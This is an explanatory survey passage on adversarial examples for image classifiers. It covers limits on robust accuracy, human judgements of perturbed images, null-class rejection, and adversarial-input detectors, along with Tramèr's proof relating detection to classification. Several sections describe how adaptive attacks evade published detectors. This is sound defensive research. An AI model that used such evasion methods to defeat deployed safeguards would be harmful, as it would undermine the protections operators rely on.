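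Requiring robustness can lower the accuracy a classifier can reach, even when no image is ambiguous. Suppose a single number describes each image, numbers from 0 to 1 are cats, numbers from 1 to 2 are dogs, and all numbers are equally common. A classifier that switches from "cat" to "dog" at 1 makes no mistakes. If an attacker can move each number by up to 0.1, a cat at 0.95 can become 1.05, which the classifier labels "dog". The images between 0.9 and 1.1, a tenth of the total, are all vulnerable, and moving the switching point protects some of them only by exposing at least as many others. No classifier can therefore have a robust accuracy above 90%.

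This cap applies only when researchers score by the original label. A picture at 1.05 shows a dog, so "dog" is correct under the error-region definition, and the classifier would lose no accuracy if researchers scored by that definition.

Zhang and Sun prove a general version. They spread each image's label over all the images within the budget and show that this never reduces the overlap between labels. They also show that images with uncertain labels lower robust accuracy more than ordinary accuracy. Their strict definition of robustness requires the output to match every label that an image can have, which is impossible if there are two. If 70% of a set of ambiguous photographs show cats, an ordinary classifier that labels them all "cat" is therefore wrong on 30% of them, but no classifier is robust on any of them. With K labels, the unavoidable robustness error is at least K/(K − 1) times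 the Bayes error, so with ten labels, a Bayes error of 5% implies a robustness error of at least 5.6%.

To calculate the cap on certified robust accuracy, they estimated how the images of each class are distributed. Certified robust accuracy is the share of test images for which a proof rules out any harmful perturbation within a given budget. For CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 2/255, they calculated a cap of 67.49%, and the best published result they cite was 62.84%.

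The theorem is more convincing than this number. The bound should apply to any classifier, yet the network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained reached 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack with a perturbation budget four times as large. An attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the two results could both be correct, but only if AutoAttack missed harmful perturbations on a large share of the images. More likely, the estimate exaggerates the overlap between classes. Zhang and Sun reconstructed the distribution of images in 3,072 dimensions by smoothing around known examples, and too much smoothing makes classes overlap.

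Some researchers object that real image classes are well separated, in which case overlap would hardly matter. Zhang and Sun reply that photography and compression lose information, and that people who relabelled CIFAR-10 disagreed about more than a third of the images. This disagreement is good evidence that some images are ambiguous, but ambiguity explains little of the calculated cap. For CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, Zhang and Sun put the Bayes error at 3.1% to 5.2% and the unavoidable robustness error at 25.0% to 32.7%. Most of the robustness error therefore comes from the assumption that differently labelled images are close together, which the objecting researchers dispute.

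The human study gives a cruder but more direct check. If 7.3% of attacked images are invalid at 8/255, the cap for that attack would be near 93%. An attacker trying to change what people see would presumably find more invalid images.

### Do people's answers depend on time and instructions?

If people's answers change with how long they look or the question they are asked, a human majority may seem too unstable to define the right label. The best-known evidence on viewing time comes from Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They added a layer to each of ten networks to imitate the blurring of the human eye, then perturbed photographs to fool all ten at once. The perturbations had an L∞ size of 32/255, four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. Thirty-eight people saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed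 by flashes of random patterns, and pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog".

People made more mistakes on the perturbed photographs than on the clean ones. They also made more mistakes than on photographs with the same perturbation turned upside down, although this difference was only marginal for spiders and snakes. The loss of image quality therefore does not explain the result. In another test, people had to choose between two wrong labels, such as "cat" and "dog" for an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog". They chose the attacker's target more often than chance.

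With unlimited time, people generally still saw the original class. Elsayed and colleagues conclude that they fooled hurried viewers without changing the true label. This part of the evidence is informal, since it relies on readers looking at the examples and on an email survey of 13 participants about an image of a spider that hurried viewers often took for a snake. Still, it is a good reason to judge images by what people see when they can take their time.

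The people who rated the deceptive CIFAR-10 images worked at their own pace, so hurry does not explain their answers. The pictures were much smaller, and the attacked network was much more robust. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier findings that attacks made against robust networks fool people more easily. When unhurried people see a dog in an altered photograph of a horse, one can say either that the attack changed the class or that it fooled the people. Elsayed and colleagues anticipate this problem and note that such cases need a better standard than human labels. For a classifier that receives only the pixels, however, "dog" is the answer the image supports.

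People's answers also depend on the instructions they are given. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) showed 200 people handwritten digits that had been altered to make a network misread them. People normally still read such digits correctly, but when asked which other digit the machine had seen, 89% of the participants picked the network's answer more often than chance. If a "4" gets the answer "7" this way, "7" is still not a correct label, because people chose it only when the instructions ruled out their first answer.

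### Confident labels for meaningless pictures

Fooling images are patterns that show no object but that a network assigns to a familiar class. Zhou and Firestone used 48 of them from earlier research, including a golden blob that the network AlexNet labelled "bagel". When people had to choose between the network's label and a random one from the set, they chose the network's 74% of the time. Some other versions of the task were harder:

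| Task | People who agreed with the network more than chance | Images with more agreement than chance |
|---|---|---|
| The network's label or a random one | 98% | 94% |
| The network's first or second choice | 91% | 71% |
| Guess the network's label from all 48 | 88% | 79% |
| "What is this?", with all 48 labels | 90% | 81% |

Asking people to name the image themselves gave almost the same result as asking them to guess the machine's answer. People even matched eight images that looked like coloured television static to the network's labels more often than chance. This suggests the labels are less arbitrary than they look. But none of these tasks let people answer "nothing", so they show only that "bagel" is a better guess than the alternatives for a golden blob, not that it is a correct label.

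An ordinary classifier must also choose one of its labels, and the softmax function can turn weak evidence for a label into high confidence. Its probabilities depend only on the differences between the logits. With three labels and logits of 5, 0 and 0, the top label gets e⁵/(e⁵ + 2), or 98.7%. It gets the same probability from logits of −5, −10 and −10. A pattern that only faintly resembles a bagel can therefore be classified as one with near-certainty if it resembles everything else even less.

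### Adding a "none of these" answer

One remedy is to add a null class, an extra output for images that belong to no other class. Roos tried this on MNIST in *Utilizing a Null Class to Restrict Decision Spaces* (2020). Finding examples to train the null class on is difficult because a 28 by 28 greyscale image can take more than 10^1888 forms, and almost none of them are digits. Roos made half of the training examples null images of up to three types: random noise, averages of two different digits, and digits cut into tiles and shuffled. The averages were meant to fill the space between classes, and the shuffled tiles kept the local texture of digits but destroyed their shape.

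The resulting networks still classified about 99% of clean digits correctly. Roos then attacked a separate network that had no null training and tested the null-trained networks on the altered digits. Networks trained on both averages and shuffled tiles almost never gave a wrong digit, whatever the size of the perturbation, because they assigned most of the altered images to the null class.

The attack took only one step and was not designed to evade the null class, so the result is little evidence of how the defence would perform against an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. The best networks also rejected nearly every image with a perturbation above 0.1 (about 25 on the 0–255 scale), including many digits that people could read easily, so the null class had largely become an attack detector.

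Vision-language models, which take an image and a written instruction and answer in text, can reject images without extra training. In *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?*, Wang and Nalisnick (2025) told several models released by February 2025 to answer "unknown" if they could not classify an image. One test used 1,800 photographs that fit one of the ten CIFAR-10 labels and 1,200 that did not. Another used 1,000 electrocardiograms (ECGs, traces of the heart's electrical activity) and 500 images of random lines. Precision is the share of rejected images that the model was right to reject, and recall is the share of images it should have rejected that it did reject.

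| Model | Photographs: precision | Photographs: recall | ECGs: precision | ECGs: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.991 | 0.718 | 0.698 | 0.308 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.964 | 0.757 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.976 | 0.986 | 0.398 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.964 | 0.974 | 0.360 | 1.000 |

The newer models did very well on photographs. On the ECG test, GPT-4o-mini rejected all 500 line patterns, but its precision of 0.360 means it also rejected about 890 of the 1,000 real ECGs. The much smaller Qwen 2 7B made almost no mistakes of either kind, so a larger model is not always better at identifying which images it can classify.

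The instruction allowing "unknown" as an answer made a large difference. One small model answered "unknown" when shown random lines, but without the instruction it described them as a normal heartbeat with the expected waves. On photographs with added noise, allowing "unknown" also made the remaining answers much more accurate.

Wang and Nalisnick tested models on 5,000 images from Galaxy Zoo 2, a project in which volunteers classify galaxies by shape. The models' accuracy fell as the volunteers' disagreement rose, but the models did not reject the disputed images effectively. The researchers also had a model describe the same image several times. Its descriptions of noisy photographs varied more as the noise increased, but its descriptions of galaxies were equally consistent whether or not the volunteers agreed. Wang and Nalisnick suspect that the models had learned too little about galaxies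 to recognise the ambiguous ones.

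## How do detectors of adversarial inputs work, and how well do they hold up?

A "none of these" answer suits images that show nothing on the classifier's list, but an attacked photograph usually still shows its cat or truck clearly, so an attack detector needs evidence other than the picture's content. Early detectors, from about 2016 to 2018, used traces left by the attacks of the time. Two detectors from 2026 rely little on such traces and instead check whether a small perturbation could have changed the label.

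### Early designs

The most direct approach is to train a second network to recognise attacked images. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, attached a small detector network to a CIFAR-10 classifier. The detector takes the output of one of the classifier's intermediate layers and returns a probability that the image was attacked. The researchers made an attacked copy of every training image, then trained the detector to distinguish the copies from the originals while keeping the classifier fixed. The method relies on attacks leaving patterns that a network can learn.

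People could not see any of these perturbations. On a test set that was half clean and half attacked, the detector was right more than 80% of the time against every attack that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30%. Detectors were less accurate on attacks that differed from the ones they were trained on. A detector trained on a ten-step attack also recognised a one-step attack, but one trained on the one-step attack did not recognise the ten-step attack. A detector trained on large perturbations often missed small ones. When Metzen and colleagues let the attacker use the detector's gradient as well as the classifier's, the detector's accuracy fell close to chance. A version trained against such attacks stayed above 70%.

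The main detector in Hendrycks and Gimpel's *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* uses principal component analysis and needs no second network. This analysis finds the directions in which training images vary and ranks them from most to least variation. The detector describes an image by one coefficient per direction, divides each coefficient by its usual spread, and computes the variance of the low-ranked coefficients. For CIFAR-10, these are the 2,500th onwards out of 3,072. Clean photographs hardly vary in these directions, so the division magnifies small disturbances. If a coefficient's usual spread is 0.001, an attack that adds 0.01 shifts it by ten times that spread.

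This score had an AUROC of 1.00 against a one-step attack on three datasets, and at least 0.92 against a multi-step attack. On MNIST, the one-step attack moved the variance more than 10 billion standard deviations from the clean average. That figure probably reflects the dataset more than the attack, because pixels near the edge of an MNIST image are almost always black, so any change to them is huge compared with their normal variation. Hendrycks and Gimpel also searched for attacks that kept the variance normal. They found none for any MNIST digit or for 92% of the CIFAR-10 images, which is encouraging, but a different search might succeed.

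Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, started from a general argument. Attacked images as a group must be distributed differently from the training data, they reasoned, since otherwise the classifier would label them correctly. They checked for a difference with a two-sample test, which takes a batch of n suspicious images and a batch of m training images and computes

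$$\mathrm{MMD} = \sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \left( \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} f(y_j) \right).$$

Here each x is a suspicious image, each y is a training image, and f is a function that turns an image into a number. The formula uses the f, from a fixed family of smooth functions, whose average differs most between the two batches. The test then resamples the data 10,000 times to estimate how often chance would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one, and flags the suspicious batch if the answer is less than 5% of the time.

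On MNIST, the test detected a one-step attack in all 200 trials using batches of 50 attacked images. An attack that altered only a few pixels required batches of 100, or 50 when the researchers tested each class separately. The test on the whole dataset failed even with 500 images when the attack targeted a decision tree, a simpler kind of classifier, and changed about one pixel per image.

An operator can use a batch test to detect that an attack is under way, but not to pick out the attacked images. The test also reacts to harmless changes. Mirrored digits had an MMD of 0.306, compared with 0.281 for a fairly weak one-step attack, 0.14 for the attack on a few pixels and 0.105 for ordinary test digits.

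To judge single images, Grosse and colleagues added an outlier class to the classifier and trained it to assign attacked images to that class. Attacked images made up a third of each training batch. The classifier then assigned nearly all digits from one-step attacks to the outlier class. For the attack that changes a few pixels, it caught 84% of the digits and misclassified the other 16%. Its accuracy on clean digits fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%. Roos later tested a similar "null class", but trained it on noise and scrambled digits instead of attacked images.

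Kimin Lee and colleagues proposed a detector in 2018 that compares an image with the classifier's training data. They recorded the numbers inside the network, called features, for the training images and computed their mean for each class. A new image gets the score

$$M(x) = \min_c \; (\phi(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (\phi(x)-\mu_c),$$

where φ(x) is the image's list of features, μ_c is the mean for class c, and Σ describes how the features usually spread around their means. This is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean, which weights a shift more heavily if it goes in a direction where the features rarely vary. The design assumes that an attack moves an image away from its own class without landing it in the middle of another.

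Feature squeezing, which Weilin Xu and colleagues introduced in 2017, simplifies the image, for instance by reducing the number of colours or smoothing neighbouring pixels, and flags it if the classifier's probabilities change a lot. The method relies on the simplification destroying adversarial perturbations while preserving the content of a clean image. Hendrycks and Gimpel had noticed in a preliminary experiment that attacked CIFAR-10 images often stopped fooling the network after a slight blur. Feature squeezing examines the classifier's output rather than the image itself, so it may miss an attack that fails to change the label. Similar stability checks can also find ordinary classification errors.

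Re-evaluations with adaptive attacks later overturned many of these early designs, including the one by Grosse and colleagues, who acknowledge this in a footnote.

### Why traces of known attacks are not enough

The early designs each rely on a property of the attacks their inventors had available, but other perturbed images may lack that property. Even if each value in a CIFAR-10 image may move by only one step up or down, there are about 10^1465 perturbed versions of that image. An attack algorithm returns one of them, so a detector trained on its results learns to recognize the kind of image that algorithm tends to produce.

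Metzen and colleagues recognise this. They say a detector can work across attacks only if the attacks choose among the many possible perturbations in a consistent way, and they suggest randomised attacks as a harder test. Hendrycks and Gimpel likewise expected attackers to get around any single narrow measure, but they hoped a combination of detectors would force attackers to make more visible changes. One of their experiments partly supports this. When they required an attack to leave the classifier's probabilities looking normal, it succeeded on 83% of images, but the average L2 size of the perturbation rose from 0.43 to 1.38.

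The general argument by Grosse and colleagues doesn't remove the fault. As a group, attacked images may always differ from training images, but the difference can change from one attack to the next and can be too small to detect in a single image. A difference also doesn't imply a perturbation, because the clean images a classifier gets wrong also differ as a group from those it gets right.

### A proof that small attacks will be caught

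One way to avoid depending on known attacks is to prove a guarantee that covers every perturbation within the budget. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, do this with two quantities. The margin q is the gap between the two highest logits. The Lipschitz constant L limits the change in the list of logits to at most L × d when the image changes by an L2 distance d.

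Suppose an attacker turns a clean image x, labelled "cat", into x′, labelled "dog", with a perturbation of length at most ε. In the clean image, "cat" leads "dog" by at least q(x). In the attacked image, "dog" leads "cat" by at least q(x′). The attack must therefore have shifted the difference between these two logits by at least q(x) + q(x′). The difference between two logits can change by at most √2 times the change in the whole list, so

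$$q(x) + q(x') \le \sqrt{2}\,L\,\varepsilon.$$

The detector has no access to the clean image x, but the margin q(x) cannot be negative, so every successful attack within the budget must satisfy q(x′) ≤ √2Lε. The detector rejects any image whose margin is at or below this threshold. With L = 1 and ε = 0.5, for example, the threshold is about 0.71, so the detector rejects an image with a margin of 0.6 and accepts one with a margin of 0.8. The proof makes no assumption about how the attacker found the perturbation, so the guarantee also holds against stronger search methods.

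The proof requires a valid L for the whole network. Zhang and colleagues tested the detector on SortNet, a network whose structure keeps L at 1. The detector caught every successful attack, but at a budget of 0.5 it also rejected 58.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images. They report 86% for a baseline that rejects an image if ε exceeds its certified radius, the distance within which the label provably cannot change. This improvement is hard to interpret. By the paper's formula, the certified radius is q/(√2L), so the two rules should reject the same images, and something other than the stated rules must account for the gap.

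For most networks, nobody knows a useful value of L. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate it separately for each image. Their simpler detector runs its own ten-step attack on the incoming image z, within the same budget ε, and stops if the label changes. Call the result z′, and let q(z′) be the lead that the original label still has there, which is negative once another label has overtaken it. The detector computes

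$$L' = \frac{q(z)-q(z')}{\sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon} \qquad \text{and rejects if} \qquad q(z)+q(z') \le \sqrt{2}\,L'\,\varepsilon.$$

Substituting the first expression into the second gives q(z′) ≤ 0. The detector therefore rejects an image exactly when its own attack changes the label.

If an attacker has pushed an image across the decision boundary with a change of length ε or less, some change of length ε or less will push it back. The detector catches the attack if it finds any change within that limit that alters the label. It raises a false alarm whenever it can do the same to a clean image, so its false alarm rate measures how easy the classifier is to attack. A second version also searches for a nearby image with a larger margin, and its results on CIFAR-10 are almost the same.

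These are the shares of clean images that the detectors rejected:

| L2 budget | SortNet with the full proof, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary network, CIFAR-10 | Adversarially trained network, CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.5% | 29.5% | 7.0% | 2.8% |
| 0.3 | 31.5% | 74.8% | 18.0% | 6.5% |
| 0.5 | 58.5% | 92.7% | 29.8% | 14.0% |
| 1.0 | 95.0% | 99.6% | | 25.0% |

The last three columns show the simpler detector's results. It detected all the successful attacks on the ordinary network, 95% to 98% of those on the adversarially trained one, and 97% to 98% of those on the vision transformer, a newer type of image network.

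The perturbation budgets are small. Moving every value of a CIFAR-10 image by the usual 8 steps (8/255) gives a perturbation with an L2 length of 1.74, and the fully certified detector rejects 95% of clean images at a length of 1.0. False alarm rates are lower on ImageNet, but a length of 1.0 spread evenly over a 224 by 224 image moves each value by only two-thirds of a step. Zhang and colleagues also tried an L∞ version of the second detector on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network. At 2/255, a quarter of the usual budget, it caught every attack but also rejected 90.5% of clean images. Adversarial training reduces the false alarms considerably because it makes the classifier harder to attack.

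### What the proof leaves out

With an estimated L′, the guarantee covers only some attacks. It covers an attack if L′ is at least as large as a value that depends on both the attacked image and its clean original. Researchers can check this in an experiment because they have both images, but an operator who has only the incoming image cannot. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 0.1, the guarantee covered 76% of successful attacks.

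That share fell to 9% when Zhang and colleagues used an adaptive attack that maximized the wrong label's margin. The simpler detector still caught all of these attacks on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, at most 2.8% of attempts both changed the label and evaded it. A more cautious estimate of L′ raised the certified share on CIFAR-10 from 9% to 98%, but it caused slightly more false alarms and took longer to run. The results are promising, but the attack did not target the detector's most obvious weakness, its ten-step search. An attacker might look for images from which that search fails to cross back over the boundary.

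The proof does not cover perturbations larger than the budget, and Zhang and colleagues concede that their detectors will miss some of them. In the example with L = 1 and a threshold of 0.71, suppose the clean image has a margin of 1 and the attacker uses a perturbation of length 2 instead of 0.5. The inequality then allows the wrong label a margin of up to 2√2 − 1, or about 1.83, which is well above the threshold. An attacker can therefore make an image look safe to the detector by pushing it far enough past the boundary.

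The paper reports no experiment with random noise, but the rule implies how the detector should behave. If noise within the budget changes the label, the fully certified detector must reject the image, because the proof covers every perturbation of that size. Random noise this small rarely changes the label, because it hardly moves an image towards the decision boundary, so the detector should reject noisy copies about as often as clean images. The proof does not cover stronger noise. In a CIFAR-10 image, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 has an L2 norm about eleven times a budget of 0.5.

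The Lipschitz-margin detector therefore rejects labels that a perturbation within the budget could have changed, whether or not anyone perturbed the image. It accepts a perturbed image that keeps its label and stays far from the decision boundary. The paper's definition of a certified detector allows this because it covers only attacks that change the label. The detector also misses ordinary mistakes that have a large margin.

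### A second network that checks the label

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, return to the idea of a second network but give it a different task from the one that Metzen and colleagues trained. Their verifier does not estimate whether someone attacked the image. It classifies the image itself, and the system rejects the first classifier's label if the verifier gives that label too little probability. The score is

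$$A(x) = 1 - p_{\text{verifier}}(\hat{y} \mid x),$$

where ŷ is the first classifier's label. If the classifier returns "cat" and the verifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.15, the score is 0.85. Each label has its own threshold, which the researchers set so that about 5% of clean images exceed it.

The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier. During training, an attack with an L∞ budget of 8/255 searches for images that make the classifier return a chosen wrong label, make the verifier stop returning the true label, and produce activations in the classifier that resemble those of genuine images of the wrong class. To measure this resemblance, Vashagh and Razavi-Far build an activation signature for each class. They select up to 256 activations that best separate genuine members of the class from attacked images that the classifier mistakes for it, and record their typical values. The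 verifier is then trained to return the original label for the attacked images and to match the classifier's output on clean ones. The system uses the signatures only during training.

They tested the system on CIFAR-10, on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and on STL-10 (larger photographs in ten categories). Each test used 1,000 attacks that had fooled the classifier and had also tried to fool the verifier. The table gives the share that the system accepted:

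| Attack | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ budget 8/255 (used in training) | 57% | 57% | 51% |
| AutoAttack followed by PGD, L∞ budget 8/255 | 57% | 56% | 51% |
| L2 attack, budget 3.0 | 96% | 95% | 38% |

More than half of the L∞ attacks got through, which is poor protection, but the older scores did far worse when Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked each of them directly. On CIFAR-10, over 99% of attacks got past a threshold on the maximum softmax probability, and all of them got past a simplified Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations between features. That distance had an AUROC of 0.006, so attacked images almost always scored as more normal than clean ones.

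The similar results for the two L∞ attacks suggest that the verifier's training generalized beyond the specific attack it was trained on. It performed poorly against the L2 attack on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, possibly because of the size of the perturbations. On these small images, training perturbations could have an L2 length of at most 1.74, so an attack with a budget of 3.0 could go well beyond them. An STL-10 photograph at its original 96 by 96 pixels allows training perturbations of up to 5.2, so the L2 attack would fall within the training range.

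The signatures contribute less than the paper's title suggests. They raised accuracy on clean images but made the verifier worse at detecting attacks. Removing them reduced the share of PGD attacks that got through on CIFAR-10 from 57% to 51%. In a separate comparison, training the verifier without attacks on it raised the share that got through from 54% to nearly 100%. The verifier therefore works mainly because it is an adversarially trained classifier. With the signatures, it caught about 43% of the PGD attacks on CIFAR-10, while the adversarially trained network that Redgrave and Czajka tested had a robust accuracy of 45.5% at the same budget. These figures measure different things, but their similarity fits the theoretical argument that detecting attacks is nearly as hard as classifying attacked images correctly.

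The verifier learns to give perturbed images their original labels, so the system should reject predictions that a perturbation has changed. If an attack fails and the classifier still labels a cat "cat", the verifier should agree and the system should accept the label. The system should also reject some ordinary mistakes, because the two networks will sometimes disagree on them. Vashagh and Razavi-Far do not measure this, and they count every rejected clean image as a false positive. Their classifier mislabels about 7% of clean CIFAR-10 images, so some of the 5.6% of clean images that the system rejects may have been misclassified.

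## Is detecting adversarial errors easier than classifying correctly?

A detector only has to notice that something is wrong with an attacked image, not work out what the image showed before. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that this gives detection only a limited advantage over classification. Anyone with a detector that handles every perturbation up to a distance ε can turn it into a classifier that handles every perturbation up to ε/2, although this classifier would take far too long to run.

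Tramèr illustrates the result with two invented claims about CIFAR-10. The first is that a classifier has 90% robust accuracy at an L∞ budget of 4/255, and the second is that a classifier with a detector has 90% robust accuracy at 8/255. The two claims are equivalent apart from computing time. In 2022, researchers would have doubted the first because the best plain classifier trained without extra data reached about 79%, but they had no comparable benchmark for the second.

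### How to count errors when a system can reject

Robust risk is one minus robust accuracy. For a classifier f, an image x with true label y, and a distance d,

$$R^{\epsilon}_{\text{adv}}(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{d(x,\hat{x}) \le \epsilon} \mathbb{1}\{f(\hat{x}) \ne y\}\right].$$

The symbol 𝟙 stands for 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 if it does not. The maximum picks the most harmful perturbed image x̂, and 𝔼 averages over images. A system g with a detector can also return ⊥, which means rejection. Its robust risk with detection is

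$$R^{\epsilon}_{\text{adv-det}}(g) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{d(x,\hat{x}) \le \epsilon} \mathbb{1}\{g(x) \ne y \ \text{ or } \ g(\hat{x}) \notin \{y, \bot\}\}\right].$$

When the system can reject inputs, an image counts as an error if the system mislabels or rejects its clean version, or gives any perturbed version a wrong label. Rejecting a clean image must count because otherwise a detector that rejected everything would have no errors. Rejecting a perturbed image doesn't count, however small the perturbation, though it does under other definitions. The risk is the fraction of images that count as errors, and robust accuracy with detection is one minus this risk.

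### Turning a detector into a classifier

Suppose a detector is robust up to distance ε. Tramèr's classifier first runs the detector on the image x̂ and returns the detector's label if there is one. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and returns the detector's label for that image. If it finds none, it guesses.

To illustrate the construction, suppose a clean image with the correct label A is at 0 on a number line, and ε is 2. The detector accepts the points from −0.2 to 0.2, labels them A, and rejects all other points between −2 and 2. If an attacker moves the image to 1, the detector rejects it. The classifier then searches from 0 to 2 and returns A, because the detector accepts only the points up to 0.2 in that range and labels them A.

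The search always finds an image the detector accepts, because the clean image is accepted and lies within distance 1 of the attacked one. Every point in the search range is also at most 2 from the clean image, and the detector never accepts a wrong label within that distance, so the label found is correct.

The guarantee does not hold beyond ε/2. Suppose the detector accepts points from 2.1 onwards and labels them B. If the attacker moves the image from 0 to 1.5, a search of the same width covers 0.5 to 2.5 and finds only points labelled B. A search wide enough to reach 0 also includes more points labelled B, so the classifier has no basis for choosing between the labels.

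The general proof replaces the number line with the triangle inequality, which states that going from x to x′ by way of x̂ is never shorter than going directly:

$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat{x}) + d(\hat{x},x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon.$$

Suppose the classifier mislabels an image x̂ within ε/2 of a clean image x. Either the detector gave x̂ the wrong label, or the search found an image x′ that the detector mislabels, which must lie within ε of x. The only other possibility is that the search found nothing, which means the detector rejects x. In each case x counts as an error for the detector, so the classifier's robust risk at ε/2 is no higher than the detector's risk at ε. The classifier is also at least as accurate on clean images, because it copies every label the detector returns.

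Engineers use the same reasoning for error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to a message so that the receiver can detect or correct flipped bits. Suppose a sender transmits 0 as 000 and 1 as 111. The receiver can detect up to two flips, because it takes three to turn one valid word into the other. The receiver can correct only one flip if it chooses the nearest valid word. One flip can turn 000 into 010, which the receiver corrects to 000, but two flips can turn it into 011, which the receiver wrongly changes to 111.

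### Turning a classifier into a detector

Conversely, one can turn a classifier that is robust up to ε/2 into a detector that is robust up to ε. The detector rejects an image if the classifier gives a different label to any other image within ε/2 of it.

Suppose images are points on a number line and the classifier is robust up to distance 1. It gives the clean image at 0 the label A, so it must also give A to every point within distance 1 of 0. An attacker then moves the image to 2. If the classifier labels the attacked image B, the detector rejects it because the midpoint, 1, is within distance 1 of it and has the label A. The clean image passes because every point within distance 1 of it has the same label.

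Tramèr states the converse for any metric: a classifier robust at one distance implies a detector robust at twice that distance. But this requires a point halfway between any two inputs, which some metrics don't guarantee. It fails, for example, for a three-bit code whose valid words are 000 and 111, with distance measured in flipped bits. A majority vote corrects any single flip, so it is robust at distance 1.5, because flips come in whole numbers. But no detector can be robust at distance 3, because three flips turn one valid word into the other. The converse does hold for the L2 and L∞ norms, which most experiments use.

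This conversion can also greatly reduce clean accuracy. The detector accepts a clean image and labels it correctly only if the classifier is robust on that image, so the detector's clean accuracy equals the classifier's robust accuracy.

The simpler detector by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues works similarly but searches out to the full budget ε. Halving the search distance would make it miss some attacks, but only on images that already count as errors because the classifier is not robust on them at ε/2. It would also reduce false alarms. For the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 0.5, the search would reach only 0.25, and the false alarm rate would fall from 29.8% to below the 18% found at 0.3.

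In the earlier example, with cats from 0 to 1 and dogs from 1 to 2, no classifier could exceed 90% robust accuracy when an attacker could move each number by up to 0.1. Adding a detector that rejects everything between 0.95 and 1.05 raises this to 95%. The detector rejects the 5% of clean images in that band, but no attack can move any other image across it. Without a detector, a classifier can reach at most 95% even if the attacker can move each number by only 0.05.

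Other proven limits on classifiers carry over to detectors at twice the distance, provided they do not depend on computing time. For instance, some tasks force a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, and the same trade-off must exist for detectors. (The paper gives the distance for detectors as ε/2, but its theorem implies 2ε.)

### Why the search is impractical

With a perturbation budget of 4/255, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to nine values, so the search covers up to about 10^2931 images. The detector is usually a neural network, and nobody knows an efficient way to find an image it accepts or confirm that none exists. PGD can look for one but may miss it. If PGD misses, Tramèr's classifier has to guess a label, while the detector in the converse construction accepts an attack.

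In *Two Heads are Better than One*, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) tried an approximate version of the converse. They used PGD to look for a change of label within 2/255 of each image and rejected the image if they found one. Against attacks with a budget of 8/255, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network scored 44.8% without rejection and 63.4% with it.

The theorem predicts a gain of about this size. The similar network that Redgrave and Czajka tested had a robust accuracy of 45.5% at 8/255 and 66.3% at 4/255, so a perfect search would turn it into a detector that scores 66.3% at 8/255. However, Palumbo and colleagues also compared several attacks on what appears to be the same system, and the strongest attack reduced its score to 45.8%. Palumbo and colleagues do not explain the difference, so the practical gain from rejection could be anywhere from 1 to 19 points.

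### Checking what published detectors imply

The theorem gives researchers a way to check a detector's reported score. They can compare it with the robust accuracy of the best classifier at half the budget. Tramèr did this for 14 published detectors. Many of the papers reported separate error rates instead of a robust risk, so he combined them into an upper bound:

$$R^{\epsilon}_{\text{adv-det}} \le \text{FPR} + \text{FNR} + R.$$

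FPR and FNR are the detector's false positive and false negative rates, and R is the error rate on clean images. For example, a CIFAR-10 detector by Jayaram Raghuram and colleagues had an FPR of at most 20%, an FNR of at most 19% and an R of at most 5%. These add up to 44%, so its risk is at most 44% and its robust accuracy with detection is at least 56%. The true accuracy could be higher, because the sum counts some images twice. An AUROC alone doesn't give a useful bound.

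The table includes detectors from earlier in this reference, as well as others by Raghuram, Miller, Roth, Jha and their colleagues:

| Detector | Images | Budget ε | Implied robust accuracy with detection at ε | Best classifier at ε/2 in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST | L∞ 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | MNIST | L2 8.9 | 74% | 0% |
| *GAT* | CIFAR-10 | L2 1.7 | 90% | 66% |
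| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Kimin Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | L2 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| Jha and colleagues | ImageNet | L∞ 2/255 | 30% | 55% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | L∞ 10/255 | 76% | 30% |

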